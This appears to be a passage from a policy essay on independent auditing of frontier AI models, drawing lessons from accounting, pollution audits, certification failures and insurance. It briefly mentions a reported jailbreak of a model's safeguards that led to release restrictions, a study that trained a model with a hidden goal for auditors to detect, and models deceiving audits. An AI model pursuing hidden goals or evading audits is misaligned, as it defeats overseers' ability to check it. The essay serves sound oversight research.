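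Edelman's account is more worrying for frontier AI than Power's. Power describes what happens inside an audited organisation, while Edelman shows how regulated companies can end up writing the standard that everyone else applies. If courts and regulators come to accept a developer's own framework and a clean audit as reasonable care, later arguments will be about whether a company has the usual documents, and it will be much harder to question whether those documents make anyone safer.

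Formal structures can still change outcomes. In a 2006 study of 708 American workplaces, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly compared diversity measures. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management, while making a person or committee responsible for progress did considerably more. A similar rule for AI might require each developer to name the person who can stop a release, and auditors to check whether that person has ever done so.

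### How American accountants gained their standards

The best historical case for passing a mandate early comes from accounting. After the crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which required companies selling shares to the public to provide accounts certified by an independent accountant. There were no official accounting standards at the time, and companies could report the same transaction in very different ways.

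Congress had considered using government auditors. Arthur Carter, who led New York's society of certified accountants, told senators that his profession could do the work. When Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited the accountants, Carter replied that their conscience did.

The McKesson & Robbins fraud showed that auditors' conscience was not a sufficient safeguard. In 1938 investigators found that the drug company, which had a respected auditor, had invented about $19 million of assets, including stock in warehouses that did not exist. The auditor had followed normal practice, which did not require inspecting the stock. In 1939 the profession told auditors to observe stock counts and confirm debts directly with customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission had meanwhile decided to rely largely on the profession for accounting standards, while keeping the power to overrule it.

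So a mandate can help a profession develop its standards, partly by making its failures public and expensive. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* argues that the EU and UK platform laws are laying the foundations for an algorithmic auditing industry in a similar way. The growth in device certifiers also suggests that mandates can have this effect.

But accounting was already an established profession when Congress required audits in 1933. New York had licensed accountants since 1896, and most large listed companies already hired auditors. Every business also kept books in roughly the same form, so an auditor could use the same skills at a railway and a drug company. Frontier AI has only a few small evaluation groups and no common form of records. Accountants also learned an essential rule from a fraud that cost investors money, but it would be too late if AI auditors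 learned the equivalent rule from a pandemic or a disabled power grid.

The accounting profession's history is therefore a good argument for requiring early audits of things auditors already know how to inspect, but a much weaker one for letting them certify that a frontier model is safe before they know how to assess its safety.

### The release restrictions of June 2026

Although the Trump administration's improvised limits on new models in June 2026 were not based on an audit law, the companies faced the same difficulty as a developer would under a vague one.

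On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, it directed agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well models could carry out cyberattacks, and to decide which ones counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order said it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

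Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 had extra safeguards for public use. The ban applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company disabled both models for everyone to ensure it complied. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

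Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders couldn't check its account against the government's evidence. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the government said a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had made the discovery.

Before Fable's launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private groups and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. By Anthropic's account, none of them had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of requests. But nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a narrower jailbreak had to be to justify withdrawing the model. Anthropic believes that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, and that a rule forbidding any such weakness would stop almost every new release.

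On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials approved customers case by case, and their criteria were unclear, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (Kundu, 2026). Sam Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers" (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access*).

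The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models on 30 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Neither side described the technical changes that led to the decision, so other developers could not learn from it how to get their own models approved.

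The delay was probably expensive. Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that developers recover much of a model's training cost in its first few months on sale, before competitors catch up. He also argues that Anthropic could have improved Fable's safeguards faster by watching how people used the model. That argument is less convincing for biological weapons, where the first successful misuse could be a disaster.

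Officials finished their voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable but wants published thresholds and fixed timelines. She points out that export controls on encryption and computer chips have long worked this way. Companies can look up the key length or processor speed that triggers a review, while the government keeps its assessment methods secret. A capability threshold would be harder to define than a key length, but developers would know from even a rough one whether to expect a review. In its statement, Anthropic also asked for a fair and transparent process under a statute.

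### How many auditors would frontier AI need?

Nobody has a reliable estimate, but a rough calculation shows what the answer depends on. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI assigns six people for four months to a fairly narrow question about whether models could secretly work against the company. That is 24 person-months. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a law covers ten developers and requires one question of this size in each of four risk areas every year:

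$$10 \times 4 \times 24 = 960\ \text{person-months}, \qquad \frac{960}{12} = 80\ \text{full-time auditors}.$$

The table changes the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Full-time auditors |
|---|---|
| Ten developers, four risk areas, one question in each, once a year | 80 |
| The same, but only five developers | 40 |
| The same as the first row, but better tools halve the work | 40 |
| The same as the first row, but auditors spend a third of their time on training and research | 120 |
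| The same as the first row, but every six months | 160 |
| The same as the first row, but three questions in each risk area | 240 |
| Three questions in each risk area, every six months | 480 |

The number of questions matters most and is the hardest to predict. Cybersecurity alone could include whether a model helps beginners, whether it helps experts and whether it can attack a network by itself. The starting figure is also uncertain, because it comes from one project's plan and Apollo might need more than four months to reach a useful answer. Still, the larger totals fall within the range that Stein and colleagues reached by a different method, scaling up the staff of existing public audit bodies.

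Even a profession of only 80 people could take years to build. If 30 people could do this work today and their number grew as fast as the number of the EU's approved certifiers did between 2020 and 2024, there would be 80 in just under four years and 240 in about eight. High fees might attract people sooner, though mostly from the labs and the evaluation groups that already do this work.

A compliance audit of the kind Illinois requires would need fewer specialists, which makes the 2028 date easier to meet. But the first audits are also more likely to concentrate on paperwork, because the available auditors will know more about that than about models.

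A legislature could reduce the shortage of auditors by starting with the most dangerous area of risk. Auditing one question about biological weapons at each of ten developers would take 240 person-months, or 20 auditors working full time for a year. The law could add other areas as more auditors qualified, and until then each report could list the risks that nobody had examined.

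## What happens when a company chooses and pays its own auditor?

Even a well-qualified auditor may play down a fault if the company can replace her for reporting it. Under the Illinois law, the FRONTIER Act and the EU's Code of Practice, developers choose their own outside checkers and will usually pay them too. The best evidence on how this affects audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

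### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat has required outside audits of highly polluting plants since 1996. The state's High Court ordered them after farmers sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Each plant hired an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

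The rules already included safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI law. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could ban those that filed false reports.

Hardly anyone trusted the audit reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

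In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They studied all 473 small and medium-sized plants that needed these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new arrangement in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

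| | Usual arrangement | Changed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the auditor** | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| **Who paid** | The plant | A central pool of money |
| **Fee** | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| **Re-checks** | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings, unannounced |
| **Pay for accuracy** | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how well an auditor's readings matched the re-checks |

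The colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within two weeks of the auditor's visit. Near the end of the second year, they also re-measured a sample of plants under the usual arrangement. The auditors of those plants did not expect this, so the researchers could see how honest they were when they thought nobody was checking.

Auditors chosen and paid by the plants they audited falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. They reported only 7 percent of plants as over the limit for airborne particles, while the re-checks found 59 percent over it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

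The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen them, so better auditors joining the new arrangement can't explain the result.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new scheme also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, therefore overstates the evidence by reporting a 28 percent cut in both. The size of the average effect also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants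 in the comparison group.

Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because honest audits changed behaviour mainly where plants had reason to fear the consequences. The regulator issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant only slightly exceeded it.

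### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of each change, because every plant in the new scheme got all the changes at once. Testing each one separately would have required many more plants. Duflo and colleagues also think some of the changes would do little alone. If a plant could still choose its auditor, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks. If nobody re-checked the work, an assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the readings as before, or take a bribe.

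Reported pollution in the new scheme jumped at the start of the second year, just when pay for accuracy began. That pay may have helped, but the researchers did not randomly assign the change, so something else might have caused the jump. Among plants under the usual arrangement, auditors also became more accurate after a college had re-checked one of their other clients in that group, which suggests that the risk of being caught mattered.

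Gujarat adopted only part of the package. Since 2015 it has assigned auditors at random and fixed their fees. But 3ie reports that in 2019 officials were still reading the audit reports themselves, with no on-site re-checks. One former official said the state had adopted only the feasible suggestions and left the rest for later. Nobody knows how much of the 80 percent improvement remains without re-checks.

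An AI law could copy the package, but four differences matter.

- **Measurement.** Two laboratories can measure the same waste water and should get similar answers. Two honest AI auditors can disagree about whether a model would help a terrorist, so a difference between them is weak evidence that either is lying. If a law paid auditors for matching a second opinion, they might learn to guess what the second auditor would say.
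- **Numbers.** Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. Frontier AI has a few developers and a few groups able to assess them, so everyone would soon know everyone else.
- **Time.** A pollution auditor can learn a plant in a day. An AI auditor may need months to learn how a developer works, which makes a new random assignment every year wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex industries.
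- **Consequences.** Gujarat's regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10 percent of the sample plants in the year before the study. Few AI regulators have comparable powers, and none has such a record of using them.

Frontier AI assessors also don't seem to resemble Gujarat's auditors before the reform. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, and nobody has shown that an established AI evaluator invented its results. The Gujarat experiment is therefore better evidence about what could happen in a compulsory market where many firms compete for clients on price than about today's small, voluntary market.

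### Andersen and Enron

Two famous failures show how the conflict of interest works when the auditors are large and respected.

Enron, a Texas energy company, used partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Accounting rules allowed this if outside investors supplied at least 3 percent of a partnership's capital, so Enron designed deals around that figure. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran some of the partnerships and profited from them.

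Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, audited Enron and also sold it $27 million of consulting work. In February 2001 its staff met to discuss whether to keep the client. They talked about the conflicts of interest of Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided they could manage the risks, according to documents described in a report from the time of the collapse on the Fox News website (2015). That August they heard about a warning from Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee. In October Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million, and it went bankrupt in December.

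Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, said in the Los Angeles Times (2002), "If you tell your client 'no' too many times, you don't have a client." He added that it was too early to tell whether the fees had influenced Andersen's judgement.

Andersen gave up its US licences in 2002, after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*, the firm's reputation was too damaged for it to become a viable business again. Andersen had far more to lose than Enron's fees, yet the partners who ran the Enron account took the risk. A threat to a whole firm may do little to deter a few people whose careers depend on one client.

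### TÜV Rheinland and PIP

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants before the products came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved PIP's quality system. PIP itself had appointed TÜV Rheinland, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017).

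TÜV Rheinland told PIP in advance when it would visit, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. So the certifier inspected a well-documented implant manufacturing process that PIP was not really following. A surprise visit or a comparison of silicone purchases with production might have exposed the fraud. But a manufacturer that can choose its certifier has little reason to pick one that insists on such checks.

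PIP went bankrupt, so injured women sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced inspections (Mezher, 2017, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*). The court left national judges to decide whether TÜV Rheinland was responsible, although DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017) describes the ruling as clearing the company. A French appeal court sided with TÜV Rheinland in 2015, and another found it negligent in 2021, eleven years after the scandal broke. The EU's newer device rules require certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

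An AI developer could deceive an auditor in the same way, by preparing one version of a model for the audit and using another. An auditor who can arrive unannounced and choose which running system to test is much harder to fool.

### Auditing the auditors

After Enron and a similar fraud at the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. The PCAOB decides who may audit public companies, inspects the auditors, investigates misconduct and sets fines. Inspectors visit the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. They review the files of selected audits to check whether the evidence supports the auditor's opinion.

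The act also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and made a committee of each company's independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Duflo and colleagues note that Congress did not adopt the idea.

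Research suggests the inspections improved audits. The most useful comparison is among foreign companies listed in the United States, which all had to follow American rules, although some of their home governments would not let PCAOB inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux found in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, but this is some of the best evidence that re-checks help even when clients keep paying their auditors. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, which suggests they trusted the figures more.

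The improvement has limits. In 2023 PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. KPMG, one of the four remaining large audit firms, also obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, with help from PCAOB employees. Its partners could then revise those files before the inspections. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

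Brundage and colleagues want an overseer for AI auditors similar to the PCAOB. The PCAOB's record supports the idea, although its future depends on politicians, some of whom have tried to abolish it. An AI version would start with a harder job, because AI auditors don't have the kind of detailed standards that PCAOB inspectors check audits against.

### How large would a penalty have to be?

A simple sum shows why an honest report can be bad business. Suppose an auditor expects $8 million in future fees from a developer, and has a 50 percent chance of losing them if she is strict. Strictness costs her $4 million on average. Suppose also that if she overlooks a serious failure, there is a 2 percent chance that anyone finds out. The penalty that would cancel out the gain from leniency is

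$$\frac{0.5 \times \$8\ \text{million}}{0.02} = \$200\ \text{million}.$$

The figures are invented, but changing them shows which reforms would help most.

| Assumptions | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| As above | $200 million |
| The chance of losing the client falls to 10 percent | $40 million |
| The chance of exposure rises to 20 percent | $20 million |
| Both | $4 million |
| The developer cannot drop or choose the auditor | None |

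Few audit firms have paid $200 million. The $100 million that EY agreed to pay in 2022, after its staff cheated on ethics exams, was then the largest fine the Securities and Exchange Commission had ever imposed on an audit firm. A specialist AI audit body could not pay $200 million. If it had $10 million, any larger fine would bankrupt it. A 2 percent chance of losing that $10 million is an expected loss of $200,000, a twentieth of what the body would gain from leniency.

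The main threat to auditors in the FRONTIER Act is the loss of their licence, a larger penalty that can still fail to deter leniency if exposure is unlikely. Suppose an audit body has five clients, each worth $8 million in future fees. Losing its licence would cost it $40 million, so a 2 percent chance of exposure means an expected loss of $800,000, less than the $4 million it stands to gain from leniency. The chance of exposure would have to exceed 10 percent before the threat outweighed that gain.

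An auditor with more clients would risk more by protecting one of them. But at a 2 percent chance of exposure, it would need 25 clients of this size for that risk to deter it, and the world has only about five frontier labs. A government might also hesitate to close one of very few qualified auditors. In 2005 American prosecutors settled a criminal case against KPMG over illegal tax shelters for $456 million instead of putting the firm on trial, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared losing another large accounting firm so soon after Andersen.

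This calculation leaves out several things that favour honesty. Some auditors would rather lose a client than lie. A strict auditor may also attract customers who want a report that others will believe. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more. Counting profit instead of fees would reduce both the penalty needed and the amount an auditor loses with her licence.

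Very large penalties would give honest auditors another reason to turn down the riskiest systems. It is safer to make misconduct more likely to be exposed, and to make it harder for companies to dismiss their auditors, than to keep raising the fine.

### Assigned auditors and pooled fees

The most direct remedy is for a public body to choose the auditor. An auditor chosen this way gains nothing from a reputation for leniency, because the developer can't hire or fire it. This would help even if only four auditors were qualified, since the benefit comes mainly from taking the choice away from the developer.

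Random assignment also limits officials' ability to favour or punish companies through their choice of auditor. In Gujarat, software assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator have a say. For frontier AI, the regulator would first have to list auditors qualified to assess each risk and exclude any with a conflict of interest. It could then pick one at random for perhaps three years and let the developer object only for stated reasons, such as a security concern.

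Even an auditor who is assigned to a developer, rather than chosen by it, may be tempted to be lenient in the hope of a well-paid job there. This matters in a field where the same few people can do both jobs. A waiting period before auditors can join a company they have audited would help, though it might discourage people from becoming auditors.

Pooling fees can support the assignment of auditors but can't replace it. If developers paid into a common fund and still chose their auditors, a lenient auditor would win more work and collect more from the fund. When auditors are assigned, pooling stops developers from bargaining the fee down until the auditor has to skip tests, as seems to have happened in Gujarat.

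Developers could afford the fund. If the 80 full-time auditors in the earlier example each cost $500,000 a year, including computing power, the fund would need $40 million a year, or $4 million from each of the ten developers. That is 0.8 percent of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and a far smaller share for the leading labs. The fund should also pay for access to the models, since even METR, which takes no fees for its assessments, accepts free credits from the companies it studies.

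Assigning auditors to developers and paying the auditors from pooled fees has the best evidence of any remedy here, provided that someone also re-checks the auditors' work. The law has to require this arrangement, because a developer that dislikes its assigned auditor will not keep that auditor voluntarily.

### Audit standards boards

Punishing an auditor for being lenient is hard if nobody has agreed what a strict audit looks like. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a permanent board to write standards for AI audits and keep revising them. Accounting, aviation and nuclear power all have bodies with a similar job.

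They go further than most supporters of standards and argue that static standards do harm. Several organisations write inconsistent rules, companies ignore many of them, and the technology soon makes the rest obsolete. Within a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model, the ability to read images and an image generator. In early 2023 outsiders built AutoGPT, a program that connects copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Earlier audits of the model had not tested for this because nobody had expected that use.

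The board would want auditors to examine how a company builds its models as well as the models themselves, because some problems, such as tampering with training data, may leave no visible trace in the finished model. Auditors would also look at safety culture, including whether junior staff can stop something that worries them. Manheim and colleagues point out that crewed spaceflight programs changed their management structures to give lower-level staff more power to veto decisions.

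Enron built its deals around a known 3 percent threshold, which supports the case against fixed standards. A board that can revise a rule in months would close such a loophole sooner than a legislature. The board would also be more likely to expose a lenient auditor, because inspectors could show exactly which test she had skipped.

But a standards board doesn't change who hires the auditor. Auditors in Gujarat had precise limits and standard methods of measurement, and many lied anyway. Developers would also try to influence the board, and they employ many of the experts qualified to sit on it. A board would therefore be useful alongside assigned auditors, but it would be a poor substitute for them.

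### Paying auditors to stay alert

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) examine how a government should pay private regulators of the kind Hadfield and Clark propose. They use evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when people copy what has worked well for others.

The first option is a bounty, which the government pays only when a private regulator catches unsafe behaviour. But when regulators work hard, AI companies behave safely, so regulators earn no bounties and stop investing in better tests. Companies can then be reckless again.

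Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays regulators even when their clients behave well, and withholds payment only if it finds that a regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

Suppose careful work costs an auditor an extra $1 million a year, and dangerous faults occur in 1 percent of audits. A $5 million bounty for finding a fault would be worth only $50,000 on average, so careful work would lose money. Under vigilant incentives, the auditor receives $5 million every year but loses it if the government finds that she missed a fault. Careful work then pays off only if a careless auditor has at least a 20 percent chance of losing the payment, because 20 percent of $5 million is $1 million.

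One weakness of the scheme is that if only 1 percent of audits involve a real fault, a careless auditor will usually have nothing to miss. The government could fix this by planting faults for auditors to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed.

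Planted faults could also solve the measurement problem that makes Gujarat's re-checks hard to copy, because the examiner knows the right answer in advance. If a fifth of audits secretly included a planted fault, a careless auditor who always missed it would face the necessary 20 percent risk of being caught. The examiner would need the developer's help to insert the fault, auditors might learn to recognise the test, and a planted fault may be easier to find than a real one. Even so, governments should try this soon, because they can start with small exercises without waiting for a disaster.

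### Could insurers do the job instead?

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a 2026 essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), objects that under the leading proposals for private oversight, developers would typically choose and pay the licensed bodies that oversee them. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a danger would have to pay for the harm, so it would have a strong reason to assess the risk properly.

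In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) explains that insurers can influence a company by requiring it to meet a safety standard before they cover it, charging it less if it takes precautions, monitoring it, and refusing to pay if it was reckless. Trout is a research fellow at a start-up that insures AI risks, although he finished the research before joining.

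His best example is nuclear power. By the 1970s insurers estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of operating a reactor, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time estimated one for every 20,000. So insurers can sometimes judge a rare danger well with very little data, at least when they know they are covering it.

But insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Specialist AI policies have limits of only $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI can reportedly get no more than about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own funds. A law requiring far more cover than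 insurers will sell would in effect ban frontier development, while one requiring only what they sell now would not cover the worst harms.

Losses from a catastrophe could exceed insurers' total capital. Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion, while American property and casualty insurers together hold roughly $1 trillion to cover every kind of loss. One faulty model could also harm thousands of customers at the same time, so insurers could not rely on only a few making claims. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion. Many then limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it, and the government had to step in.

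The limit on a policy also weakens the insurer's reason to care. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and its developer has $300 million of cover. The expected yearly loss to society is $1 billion, but the insurer's share is only

$$0.001 \times \$300\ \text{million} = \$300{,}000.$$

The insurer would not spend $1 million a year to remove this danger, although society should gladly spend hundreds of times as much.

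Insurance doesn't fully remove the conflict of interest either, because the developer would still choose its insurer. An insurer can also save money by hiring lawyers who keep evidence of negligence from coming out, and Trout says this has sometimes happened in cyber insurance. The largest companies could meet an insurance mandate by insuring themselves through a subsidiary, which would have little independence. Google and Microsoft already insure some risks this way.

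Trout would prefer AI companies to form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its customers. Each company would then have a financial reason to worry about the others' safety, and no single company would control the board. If that failed, the government could require AI companies to carry insurance and make insurers provide it through a shared pool. The nuclear power industry has both a mutual and a pool. But a mutual of five AI labs could not pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, and members that compete fiercely might not want to show one another how their models work.

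AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds as a source of more capital. Investors would put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer, but could lose their money if a defined disaster occurred. Regulators might be able to use the bonds' price as a warning, but investors would need reliable information about the models to price the bonds.

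CSIS, a Washington think tank, says the same lack of information is the main obstacle for insurers, who can't see which safeguards a company actually uses. It recommends that government-licensed audit bodies provide this information. Insurance would therefore increase the need for auditors, but insurers could be better than the companies themselves at choosing them. A law could require companies to insure against harms that insurers can afford to cover, such as data theft or faulty automated decisions, and let the insurer appoint the auditor. The insurer would lose money if the auditor were too lenient about these harms. It would have much less reason to insist on a strict audit for a catastrophe that would cost far more than the policy limit, so a public body should assign the auditor for those risks and re-check the work.

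## When does reliance on audit bodies make oversight weaker?

Assigned auditors with guaranteed fees would have little reason to favor a developer. But even honest audits can weaken oversight if people trust them too much or give up other protections in exchange for them. This risk is especially high for the institutions-first approach, because it relies on audit bodies before anyone has settled what a good audit is.

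### When people read a narrow check as a general clearance

Suppose an auditor confirms that a developer ran the biology test it had promised. The developer announces that its model has passed an independent safety audit, and a hospital buys the model because of the announcement. Nobody has lied, but the hospital is relying on the audit to show that the model gives patients safe advice, which the auditor never checked.

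Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what an audit covers and what people think it covers. In her 2026 Oxford Business Law Blog analysis *AI Gatekeepers*, Katja Langenbucher, a professor of banking regulation at Goethe University, warns of such a gap in AI. Firms that help companies show they comply with AI laws usually check one narrow issue, while the public assumes that their certificates cover much more. Researchers haven't agreed on what "fairness" and "explainability" mean, so two honest firms could use the same word on their certificates for different things.

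Langenbucher also points out that new audit firms have little reputation to lose. An established accounting firm risks its reputation with every certificate, because a scandal can drive away clients everywhere. A firm that opened last year risks much less, so it has a rational incentive to issue overly positive certificates. This argument fits new compliance firms better than it fits METR, whose reputation among researchers is one of its main assets. Even an established firm's reputation isn't a complete safeguard, as Arthur Andersen showed.

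Website certification is a close precedent. From the late 1990s, TRUSTe offered a seal to websites that published a privacy policy and promised to follow it, much as an AI developer promises to follow its own framework. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared certified sites with others, using ratings of which ones sent spam or spread unwanted software. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Dubious sites had a strong reason to seek the seal to reassure visitors, and they could qualify honestly with a policy that promised very little. TRUSTe also depended on fees from the sites it certified, which may explain part of the result.

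People could easily misread AI audits in the same way. About three in four Californians want the government to require testing of advanced models, according to a Carnegie survey cited in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Many of them would probably assume that an "audited" model had been tested for danger, although a compliance auditor may never query the model. The commentary in Fortune expresses hope that independent verification will become a trusted signal, as financial audits did. A narrow audit can do more harm as trust in that signal grows.

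One possible remedy is to punish auditors who mislead people. NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department, has discussed making AI auditors liable for "false assurance of compliance". Langenbucher opposes strict liability, under which an auditor would have to pay even if she had been careful. People would sue auditors over matters they never agreed to check, and auditors would monitor excessively to protect themselves. It would be fairer to hold an auditor liable for what her report states, and the developer for any broader claim it makes about the report.

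Langenbucher proposes that audit firms disclose their methods collectively and publish a compact certificate or score for each client. Disclosing methods is sensible, but a single score would be easy to misread. A short table listing each risk as "passed", "failed" or "not examined" would be harder to misuse. Regulators could then spot false assurance by comparing the table with the developer's advertising. A company that cites an audit as assurance about a risk marked "not examined" has misled its customers.

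### When a certificate replaces liability

Under a safe harbour, a certificate protects the developer from lawsuits. The first AI version of California's SB 813 offered this protection, and Dean Ball's plan for private governance depends on it.

Supporters of legal protection for audited developers have three good arguments. Courts have rarely dealt with harm from frontier AI, so a careful developer can't know how much care a judge will consider enough. Legal protection also gives developers a reason to admit auditors without a mandate, and auditors can act before anyone is hurt, while lawsuits usually come afterwards. Finally, the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent against the worst disasters, because the developer would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage.

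Experience with vaccines supports the first argument. In the 1980s, lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the American market. In 1986, Congress gave manufacturers more predictability by limiting the lawsuits and creating a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, to compensate people injured by vaccines.

Some evidence also suggests that less liability can make people safer. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against small-aircraft manufacturers over planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that planes had fewer accidents after passing that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. But the manufacturers had designed those planes many years earlier and had few safety decisions left to make. An AI developer is still making such decisions, and the victims of a cyberattack have no comparable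 way to protect themselves.

The strongest argument against a safe harbour is that it removes the developer's financial reason to do more than the auditor requires. Suppose engineers find a fault that is not on the auditor's list. Fixing it would cost $3 million and would lower the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point, which is worth

$$0.01 \times \$1\ \text{billion} = \$10\ \text{million}.$$

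Reliance on audits can weaken oversight when passing one protects a developer from liability. Suppose a developer finds a fault that isn't on the auditor's list. Fixing it would cost $3 million, and leaving it would expose the public to an expected loss of $10 million. The developer would fix the fault if it expected to pay for an accident, but with full legal protection it saves $3 million by doing nothing. It then has no financial reason to do more than the list requires, and nobody yet knows how to write a complete list.

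Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, argues in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* that a safe harbour attracts developers only while they fear ordinary liability. If legislators made the law on AI accidents clear and reasonable, careful developers would have less need for a certificate. Anyone who wants the scheme to succeed therefore has a reason to leave the law confusing.

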